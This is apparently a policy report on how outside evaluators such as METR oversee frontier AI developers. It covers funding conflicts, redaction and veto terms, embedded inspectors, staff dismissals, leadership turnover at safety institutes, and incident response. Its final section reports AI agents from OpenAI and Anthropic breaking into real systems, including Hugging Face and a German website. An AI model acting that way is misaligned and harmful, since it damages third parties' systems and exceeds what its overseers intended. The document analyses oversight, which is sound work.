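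Donors are the largest omission. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but that wouldn't exclude an evaluator whose main donor held billions of dollars' worth. It would help if AEF-1 also called for any donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of an evaluator's income to state whether it holds shares in the developer or a competitor, and roughly how much of its wealth they represent. This would be simple for Epoch AI, which would have to ask only one grant-maker.

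### How the evaluators can reply

Evaluators have few people to choose from, and barring everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would remove many of the people best able to spot a misleading claim. This is a strong argument against strict recusal, but not against disclosure, which doesn't stop anybody from working.

But disclosing a conflict of interest can make bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this interest, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. An evaluator that has published a long list of its ties may similarly feel freer to let them influence its work. For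 a tie as direct as job talks, stepping aside is safer than disclosure alone.

METR's best reply is its record of criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and people's poor record of judging such things about themselves. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

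An evaluator on Anthropic's payroll would have had little reason to publish either review. The May review is the stronger evidence of independence, because in it METR criticised the quality of Anthropic's reasoning. A warning that AI is advancing dangerously fast might suit donors who already believe it, and even some investors, but nobody with money in Anthropic gains from published criticism of its analysis. The two reviews make the accusation of outright capture hard to sustain, but they don't rule out that friendlier relations led METR to soften its wording elsewhere.

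Using several evaluators would also help. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to do this and to let the evaluators show where their conclusions differ. The benefit depends on the evaluators having different donors, offices and friends. A developer could pair METR with a government institute or a university group that has no link to Anthropic's early investors.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The cost would be small compared with $71 million, and METR's staff would no longer have to guess what a reasonable outsider would think of them.

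## Who controls access and publication

Developers control what METR can examine and how much of its work the public can read. That would remain true even if an accounting firm cleared METR of every conflict of interest.

Readers can find it hard to judge the cuts that a developer makes to a report. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a METR employee, Sato, listed the redactions in a LessWrong forum comment. They covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. In 2026, METR put a statement about redactions at the top of its major reports.

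### METR's terms in 2026

Three contractual rights matter most for control over access and publication. A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information from the report, a publication veto lets it block the whole report, and an exit right lets it leave the evaluation before there is anything to publish. METR's 2026 engagements combined these rights in different ways.

| Engagement | Veto | Redaction | Other terms |
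|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | None | Each company could remove or anonymise its non-public information | A company could leave silently at any point before it approved its information for release |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Yes | Yes | METR could publish only if Anthropic didn't object |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November | None listed | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on it |

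METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the May process. METR could read even the raw text of the models' reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor changes in response. This was progress, because some earlier contracts had required a company's approval before METR could publish.

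Silent exit is the most worrying of the May terms because it can distort the public record even if nobody alters the text. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and four have serious problems. If two of those four leave quietly, readers see two bad results out of eight, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. METR named four participants in its pilot, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left. Announcing the participants at the start would solve this, though it might deter a nervous company.

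METR wrote that it accepted such terms because its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls. It set "a relatively high bar for what redactions we pushed back on", left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Some details that supported its main claims were also redacted without a note, because METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

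Dropping a weak claim of little relevance is ordinary editing, provided METR was as strict with flattering claims. Avoiding comparisons between companies was probably a greater loss to the public. Customers and regulators would like to know whether one company is much worse than the others, and few outsiders have been as well placed as METR to tell them. The effect of the high bar for challenging redactions is the hardest to assess, because only METR and the companies know what the redactions removed.

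METR stands by its conclusions, and it published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in the same month. The admission is therefore good evidence that METR softened minor parts of the report, but not that its main findings were wrong. It also shows the limits of independent funding, since METR had no fee at stake but could still lose future access.

A reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in May. But in September the leading developers promised to give outsiders access, so losing a respected evaluator would now embarrass them more, and METR should be able to bargain harder.

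Anthropic's veto over the October review was a cruder form of control. METR published the review, so Anthropic didn't use the veto. But even an unused veto can influence a report, because an evaluator that has spent weeks on a draft has a reason to remove anything that might lead the company to block it.

METR's own rules also limit what its staff can say publicly. As of February 2026, METR told staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and to leave overall comparisons between developers to official communications. They were also to avoid confirming that METR lacked access to something, since this could reveal information by elimination. No developer would share its secrets without rules like these. But under these rules, a METR researcher who thinks a report is too soft has no way to say so in public, which makes the terms for the official report more important.

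### What private access can reveal

An evaluator that has seen the unredacted version of a document can at least tell the public whether the redacted text would change a reader's overall understanding. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its risk report. It also shared the unredacted version of its later report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

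The benefit was clearest with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

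The correction slightly embarrassed Anthropic and relied on non-public information that the company had a right to redact, but Anthropic let METR publish it. This is modest evidence that the company doesn't redact information just to avoid criticism.

### The November assessment

METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most important test of these terms so far. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. This access was deep, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

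METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add together, Anthropic's progress without the extra help from AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

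The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

A reader with only these figures could reasonably believe either that progress had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more efficient training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could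 not discuss.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A second opinion is most needed when evidence is this ambiguous, but nobody outside the two organisations could give one.

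Anthropic also narrowed the investigation while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached any conclusion. This is more serious than redacting a finding, because nobody outside the company learns the answer. An evaluator whose finding is redacted still knows it and may be able to warn readers that something is missing. The check would also have been a useful test of whether a company that promises to slow down is doing so.

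METR reported the cancelled check, and acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. An evaluator that cared only about staying on good terms would have said less. (The team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.)

### Terms for embedded evaluators

In October, Anthropic hosted six METR staff in its offices and gave them company equipment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions but can require some redactions.

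These terms are good by the standards of the field. The comparison with the company's own risk team is especially useful because METR can complain if Anthropic's staff can open a file and METR can't. A promise of "deep access" alone would be much easier for the company to redefine.

The agreements that OpenAI signed in November look more like separate projects, such as Transluce's six-week pilot and Apollo Research's four months on site. A project with a fixed question is easier to staff and secure, and may produce better science. But a company that agrees the question in advance has some idea of what the evaluator will find, and a six-week project may end before anything goes wrong. In December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, a complaint that resembles METR's experience with the cancelled check at Anthropic.

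Both companies now have several evaluators, as the AI Evaluator Forum requested in its September open letter. The Forum also asked that evaluators be free to show where their conclusions differ, which is harder to satisfy. If Anthropic redacted the same evidence from two reports, readers might learn that the evaluators disagreed without being able to tell who was right.

A donor-funded evaluator would benefit more from guaranteed access after an unflattering report than from the guaranteed funding the letter requested. A developer could promise to let the team stay for, say, two years unless there is a security breach or an agreed outside arbitrator ends the arrangement early. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have offered this.

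### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a more instructive precedent for embedded evaluators than bank supervision, the comparison Amodei made. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. The inspectors are federal employees, and the plant can't choose or dismiss them. Reactor owners pay most of the Commission's budget, but through compulsory fees.

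Inspectors can stay at one plant for up to seven years. This gives them time to learn how the plant works while limiting how close they get to its managers. METR would find it harder to rotate its staff because it has so few.

Federal rules give the inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, once they meet the identification, security and radiation protection requirements. The plant must give them free office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The Commission publishes its inspection reports and decides whether to grant a company's request to withhold trade secrets.

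On paper, METR's everyday access at Anthropic is similar to a resident inspector's. But a utility that locked out an inspector would risk its operating licence, whereas Anthropic would only be breaking a promise if it locked out METR. Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR could still tell the public that it had been thrown out, which would hurt a company that has made embedded evaluators the first step of its plan. But a developer in serious trouble might decide that bad publicity would do it less harm than letting the evaluators stay.

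Legal authority doesn't guarantee good inspection. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed the acid damage to its reactor lid, even though they had detailed licence conditions and decades of engineering standards to check the plant against. Embedded AI evaluators have neither, so they would have to exercise more judgement and explain more in their reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

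Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported two very different explanations for the firings.

OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the stated problem was how communication with METR was handled, and talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals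 had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator might still share something company policy forbids, particularly if the policy is vague about evaluators. Outsiders can't determine what happened without seeing the messages and the investigation's findings. METR and OpenAI evidently kept working together, since they signed an embedding agreement about five weeks later.

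The dismissals could damage evaluation even if they were fully justified. A cautious OpenAI employee may now ask a manager or a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, and the company would then know the question and could shape the answer. METR's November assessment relied partly on interviews with about 15 people at Anthropic, and similar interviews at OpenAI would be much less informative if staff were afraid to speak freely.

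A written protocol would help. It could list what staff may share with an evaluator without asking anyone, name the few subjects that need approval (model weights, for example), and allow interviews without managers present. A developer could still discipline someone who leaked secrets to a journalist or a rival, but it would be harder to dismiss someone for answering an evaluator's question.

### Secrecy and public evidence

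Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material on the public's behalf and share their reasoned conclusions, with whatever evidence they can. In a letter to MPs, White also worried that the redacted material could speed up other developers' work.

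That last argument is hard to assess because it serves Anthropic's commercial interests and its stated safety aims equally well. If a new training method doubled the speed of progress, publishing it would help Anthropic's competitors and speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. But he accepted, by requesting a confidential copy, that Anthropic may have good reason not to publish.

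Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the case for publishing as much as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. She thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anybody to verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and sees three benefits in publishing it:

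1. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy and test them. They find it legally and socially difficult to share such details privately.
2. Scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They stand to be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from faster progress.
3. Readers could judge the evaluators, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

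The first benefit is a strong reason to publish how a company monitors its agents or tests their alignment, but a much weaker reason to publish the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted in November, since other companies could use those to build more powerful models. Cotra's proposal and Anthropic's policy therefore conflict less than they appear to. A sensible rule would make it easy to publish evidence about safeguards, unless it would help an attacker, and harder to publish evidence about how to train better models.

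The third benefit applies to all evidence, including the most sensitive, and confidential readers could provide some of that benefit. If a second evaluator, a regulator and a parliamentary committee had all read the full November report, the public would have more than METR's word that the evidence supported the conclusion. But this would do little to bring in the outside scientists in Cotra's second point, who might have noticed something the official readers missed.

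Redactions could also expire. Anthropic's training-efficiency figures might be valuable to a rival in November 2026 but nearly worthless two years later. A contract could require the developer to release redacted material after 18 months unless it persuaded an arbitrator to extend the period. The evidence would come too late to influence the decisions it concerned, but evaluators would know that people would eventually check their judgement.

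Even evaluators willing to publish their work don't publish everything. Cotra acknowledges that METR described how it investigated the Hugging Face incident but didn't release its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could. That would be a reasonable standard for other reports, but by METR's own account, the November assessment falls well short of it.

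### Rights that would need a law

Developers could grant many of these rights by contract. They could give up vetoes and the option to end access quietly, guarantee a minimum period of access, let an arbitrator decide disputed redactions, and allow evaluators to disclose any evaluation the company cancels. But contracts won't work if a developer refuses to sign one or would rather break it than let an investigation continue.

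A right of access therefore requires a law. The EU already has powers over models on its market, but it is less clear whether those powers cover models a developer uses only in-house. A useful law would cover those models explicitly and let the inspector choose the questions, so that a company couldn't cancel an inconvenient check halfway through.

Public authorities would also need a right to read unredacted reports. In the United States, Congress can already subpoena documents. Mowshowitz supports a proposal to use that power on Anthropic, though he accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. A House of Commons committee can also demand papers, but it can do little to enforce the demand against a company based abroad. A standing duty to give the regulator every evaluator's full report would be more reliable than asking for one report at a time. The regulator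 could then decide which redactions were justified, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

Evaluators need legal protection when they find something urgent that their contract forbids them to disclose. American law already protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. But a model may be dangerous even if no one has broken the law, so the protection should also cover reports of serious risks.

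Developers' own staff face a similar gap. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, protects employees responsible for safety who report certain catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators. Adding evaluators approved by a public authority would protect employees who told them about such dangers, but not anyone who gave the same secrets to a competitor.

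## Leadership failure and succession

Contracts and laws can protect an evaluator's access, but they can't ensure that the evaluator is well run. Its head may leave, do the job badly, or annoy someone with the power to dismiss them. The table separates four kinds of event because different people are able to notice and act on each.

| Event | Who notices | Who can act | What keeps the work going |
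|---|---|---|---|
| Planned handover | Everyone, months ahead | The board or minister | The outgoing head, until a successor is ready |
| Sudden departure | Everyone, at once | The board or minister, in a hurry | A deputy who can sign reports and contracts |
| Failure or misconduct | Staff, often long before the board | The board or minister, if staff can reach them | Managers who don't owe their jobs to the head |
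| Removal for an unwelcome finding | Perhaps nobody outside | A court, a parliament or the press, since the usual authority did the removing | Colleagues willing to publish the finding anyway |

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the head of an evaluation body committed misconduct or only published an unwelcome finding, because a minister who dislikes a report will probably call the head incompetent.

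No AI evaluator appears to have lost its leader over a finding, but this is only mildly reassuring because there are few of these bodies and most are only a few years old. This has happened in official statistics, which is similar work. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth. He accused her of rigging the figures but offered no evidence. Her four-year term, then in its second year, didn't protect her. But her deputy took over, and the bureau published the next month's figures on schedule.

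### Who can dismiss the head

A charity's board usually chooses its own new members. No developer or minister can vote them out, so a director who publishes an unwelcome report is fairly safe. But founders often recruit the first members from their friends and supporters. If those members ignore a director's failings, nobody else can easily replace the board. A charity regulator or a court can step in, though usually only over serious wrongdoing.

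A board may also be unable to use its power. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board of an evaluator with 25 technical staff would be at least as vulnerable if those staff sided with the founder, since most of them could quickly find other jobs.

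In a company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Owners tend to act quickly when profits fall, but an evaluator that has become lenient may be very profitable. Accenture can replace the leaders of Faculty, which evaluates Anthropic's models, for its own commercial reasons. Accenture's shareholders probably wouldn't ask why, because evaluation work brings in so little of the company's revenue.

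A pooled fund could have a board drawn from several groups, so that no single group could dismiss its head. But the PCAOB, the American audit overseer, shows why it matters who appoints the board. Its members serve five-year terms, and the SEC could remove them only for good cause until the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, in June 2021, and the next permanent chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after the SEC's chairman asked her to resign. Both changes came within about six months of a new president taking office. One advantage of a fund over the other models is that it can pay several evaluators and, if the head of one fails, give the work to another.

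Ministers can usually act fastest, but the minister whom a finding embarrasses may also be the person who can remove its author.

### The American and British institutes

| Institute | Head | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | She announced her departure |
| US | Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | The government chose somebody else |
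| US | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | He resigned |
| US | Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | – |
| UK | Oliver Ilott | From the founding to August 2025 | He won promotion |
| UK | Adam Beaumont (interim) | From autumn 2025 | The government named a permanent director |
| UK | Henry de Zoete | Named in August 2026 | – |

Kelly left the American institute about two weeks after a change of president, which put its direction in doubt (Insurance Journal, 2025). The clearest case of political interference is that of Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that it simply decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly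 out of antipathy towards Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. If that is right, Burns lost the post partly because of a former employer, before having time to produce any findings.

Fall's departure is harder to interpret. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. But in April the department had called Fall the "next Director", and the statement that Mitchell quoted didn't mention a time limit. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the White House's reported ousting of both men. There is good evidence that the White House ousted Burns, but little that it ousted Fall.

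The centre's recent silence began before the vacancy, so the vacancy can't explain it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented an executive order. Fall was still in charge then. By June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was asking the White House to let publication resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

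The US centre seems to have stopped reporting publicly on American models and publishing the findings on propaganda in Chinese models that Khanna wanted back. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists a joint evaluation with the UK institute, which Khanna's letter identifies as a July study of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It also lists work on a Chinese model released in August, and more recent guidance under the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

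The effect on staff is unclear. The Associated Press mentioned departures but gave no number. Transformer's sources said testing continued and the centre still had some of the best technical people in Washington.

Its chain of command has become confusing. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre in about April, and the White House then planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to them. In November the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced one of the two, Sean Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. But if its scientists now disagreed with a developer about a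 dangerous model, the dispute could go to Raman, the commerce secretary or the White House, and it isn't obvious who would make the final decision.

Britain's institute also went most of a year without a permanent head, but the gap did less visible damage. Ilott moved up to become interim director general for AI at DSIT, and his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AISI among his responsibilities. Beaumont, the new director, therefore worked under his predecessor, which is useful for a newcomer but makes the founder's decisions awkward to undo. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted his appointment as a step towards security and defence.

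AISI had also lost part of its chief technology officer's time when Jade Leung began splitting the week between AISI and Downing Street in August 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Even so, Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for models released in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. AISI is much larger, so it could better withstand a gap in its leadership. Beaumont also had only one institute to run, whereas Raman is acting director of the American centre while also running NIST.

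The British government advertised the permanent post publicly. Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI* lists a salary of £100,000 to £162,500, with a maximum only £17,500 higher than AISI has offered for other senior jobs. The job went to de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

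### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had about 440 staff and a charity's board, but it relied heavily on a five-year government grant of £100 million. This combination makes its troubles in 2025 instructive, although it is not an evaluation body in the usual sense.

In December 2024, more than 90 staff signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair that he wanted it to concentrate on defence and national security and to have executives with a suitable background. He warned that the government might review its long-term funding the following year. In August, staff filed a whistleblowing complaint with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public money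 and presiding over a toxic culture, and warned that the institute could collapse if it lost its grant. The Commission said it was assessing the concerns to decide whether it had a role. On September 4 Jean Innes, the chief executive since 2023, announced that she would step down. The institute went ahead with the shift towards defence.

Staff had complained nine months before Innes resigned, and the trustees could have replaced her at any point in that time. Kyle could not legally dismiss a charity's chief executive, but he could threaten its grant. Outsiders can't tell whether the staff or the minister had more influence on her resignation, because both were pressing for a change of leadership.

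Kyle wanted the institute to do different work and was not trying to suppress a result. But a minister or dominant donor who did want to suppress one could write much the same letter. As far as is publicly known, Coefficient Giving has no vote on Epoch AI's leadership, but it provides so much of Epoch's funding that a request for a new director would be hard to ignore.

### METR's change of director

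METR's first change of leadership was much calmer. On April 26, 2024, METR announced that Emma Abele, until then its president, would become executive director, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, would become head of research. Staff already knew Abele, and Barnes, who best understood the research, stayed to work on it. The Audacious grant came less than six months later, so the change evidently didn't deter donors.

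By mid-2025 Barnes was chief executive again, and by September 2026 METR also had a new president, Chris Painter, who gave evidence to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident. A founder who stays can step back in if a successor leaves or the job doesn't suit them. But staff may keep taking their problems to the founder, which makes it hard for anyone else to lead.

### Research on founders and agency heads

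A sudden loss can do much more harm. The economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied Norwegian companies whose founders had died, because a death, unlike a resignation, usually has little to do with how the business is doing. On average, these companies lost about 60% of their sales and 17% of their jobs compared with similar companies whose founders had lived. Many were small, so they resemble METR more than a large corporation does. But the figures are best treated as a pessimistic guide, because a charity with two years of committed grants can lose its founder without immediately losing its income, and most founders who leave can still be consulted.

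Few charities prepare for either kind of departure. *Daring to Lead*, a 2011 survey of about 3,000 heads of American nonprofits, found that two-thirds expected to leave within five years, while only 17% of the organisations had a written succession plan.

For public bodies, some of the best evidence comes from central banks. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries with how often their governors changed. In industrial countries, stronger legal protection went with lower inflation. In developing countries the law made little difference, but countries that changed governors often had higher inflation, though some of them may have dismissed governors because inflation was high. The three economists treated more than about one change every four years as a warning sign, because governors would then serve shorter terms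 than a typical government. The American AI institute exceeded that rate, losing three directors in the 18 months from February 2025.

Legal independence can also encourage governments to appoint their allies. The political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 West European countries. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job at agencies with more formal independence. Governments may take more care to choose a friendly agency head when they can't dismiss one later. A law that protected AISI's director from dismissal would therefore need to cover the appointment too, as the law on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) does.

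Neither study is a close match for an evaluation body of 30 to 300 people. Central banks and regulators have powers that make their top jobs worth capturing. A government that dislikes a small evaluator without powers can ignore it. Transformer reports that the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but that its findings had little influence on the decision.

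### Protecting the work from trouble at the top

If the head of a public evaluator served a single fixed term of five or six years, they would have no reappointment to seek. But McEntarfer's case shows that a fixed term gives little protection if the president can end it at will. A rule allowing removal only for cause would require the government to give a reason, such as misconduct or long neglect of the job, that a court or parliamentary committee could examine. American courts might not uphold such a rule. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would give the American centre a basis in law. Transformer expects this to help insulate the centre from politics, and it would certainly make the centre harder to abolish, but Transformer's account does not suggest that it would protect the director.

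In a charity of 30 people, allowing the board to remove the director only for cause could do more harm than good, because a bad director might drive away half the staff during the legal dispute. A two-thirds vote of the board, with written reasons, would probably be enough.

An evaluation body under any of these models could afford a deputy with the authority to approve reports for publication and sign contracts. The deputy should also already know the people at the developers, and won't be ready to take over if the founder personally handles every negotiation with a company such as Anthropic.

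Staff will usually be the first to see that a director is softening reports. They need a way to report this to a board member whom the director didn't recruit, and then to someone outside the organisation. British law protects workers who take concerns about a charity to the Charity Commission. An internal route is especially important at METR, which bans staff from discussing non-public information, because an employee with a complaint about a report can't take the details to the press.

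An outside review can quickly establish whether a head has failed, before people judge by rumour. On November 26, 2025, the OBR's budget forecast became accessible online about 40 minutes before the chancellor's speech. The OBR's non-executive members investigated with help from an outside cybersecurity expert and published their report on December 1. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day, while the other two members of the OBR's leading committee stayed in post. The OBR has about 50 staff, roughly as many as a large AI evaluator.

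Access agreements should remain in force when an evaluation body changes director. If a developer can reopen the terms whenever a director leaves, it can wait for a vacancy and ask the interim director for redaction rights that the previous director refused.

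## Urgent incidents

An evaluation body can't put off an emergency for a month until a new director arrives, as it could an ordinary evaluation. If AI agents are attacking somebody's systems, or have only just stopped, the body needs staff who can drop their other work that day and money that no donor or client has restricted to other projects. It needs access to the developer within hours, and someone must have the authority to make the developer preserve evidence. The body also needs a way to warn people who are still at risk without spending weeks negotiating the wording.

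No evaluation body is known to have had all of this in the summer of 2026, when agents from several developers broke into real systems.

### From the attack to the published findings

Fortune (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstruct the early dates of the Hugging Face intrusion from the two companies' disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the start | Event |
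|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 0 | OpenAI's agents begin the attack |
| July 13 | 4 | The attack ends |
| July 16 | 7 | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it |
| July 20 | 11 | OpenAI realises that the agents were its own |
| July 21 | 12 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 29 | 20 | METR and Redwood Research start work at OpenAI |
| August 26 | 48 | METR and OpenAI publish their findings |

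(METR dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face itself to July 11, which would make each interval two days shorter.)

The attack had ended a week before OpenAI raised the alarm, so no outside evaluator could have stopped it after that point. Recognising the problem sooner would still have helped, since OpenAI reports that agents went on compromising its own systems until July 19. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 16 without realising that its own agents were responsible.

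Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about the summer's hacking only because the companies chose to disclose it. (Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers.) That isn't quite right, because Hugging Face spoke first. The argument better fits another OpenAI incident. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board, but the public didn't find out until September 4. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI reported the incident through the EU's system, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, but the United States has no equivalent federal law.

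Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models. Its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluded that the models had acted recklessly but had not tried to hide it. Anthropic also agreed to an outside inquiry in September, at least a month after its first disclosure. OpenAI had outsiders in its offices eight days after its own disclosure. A delay matters less once the danger has passed, but outsiders who arrive late depend more on the company's account of what happened.

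### METR's proposal and OpenAI's terms

In a proposal published on July 28, METR asked developers to log every case in which agents clearly violated human intentions, and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the developer's investigation in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents for its Frontier Risk Report.

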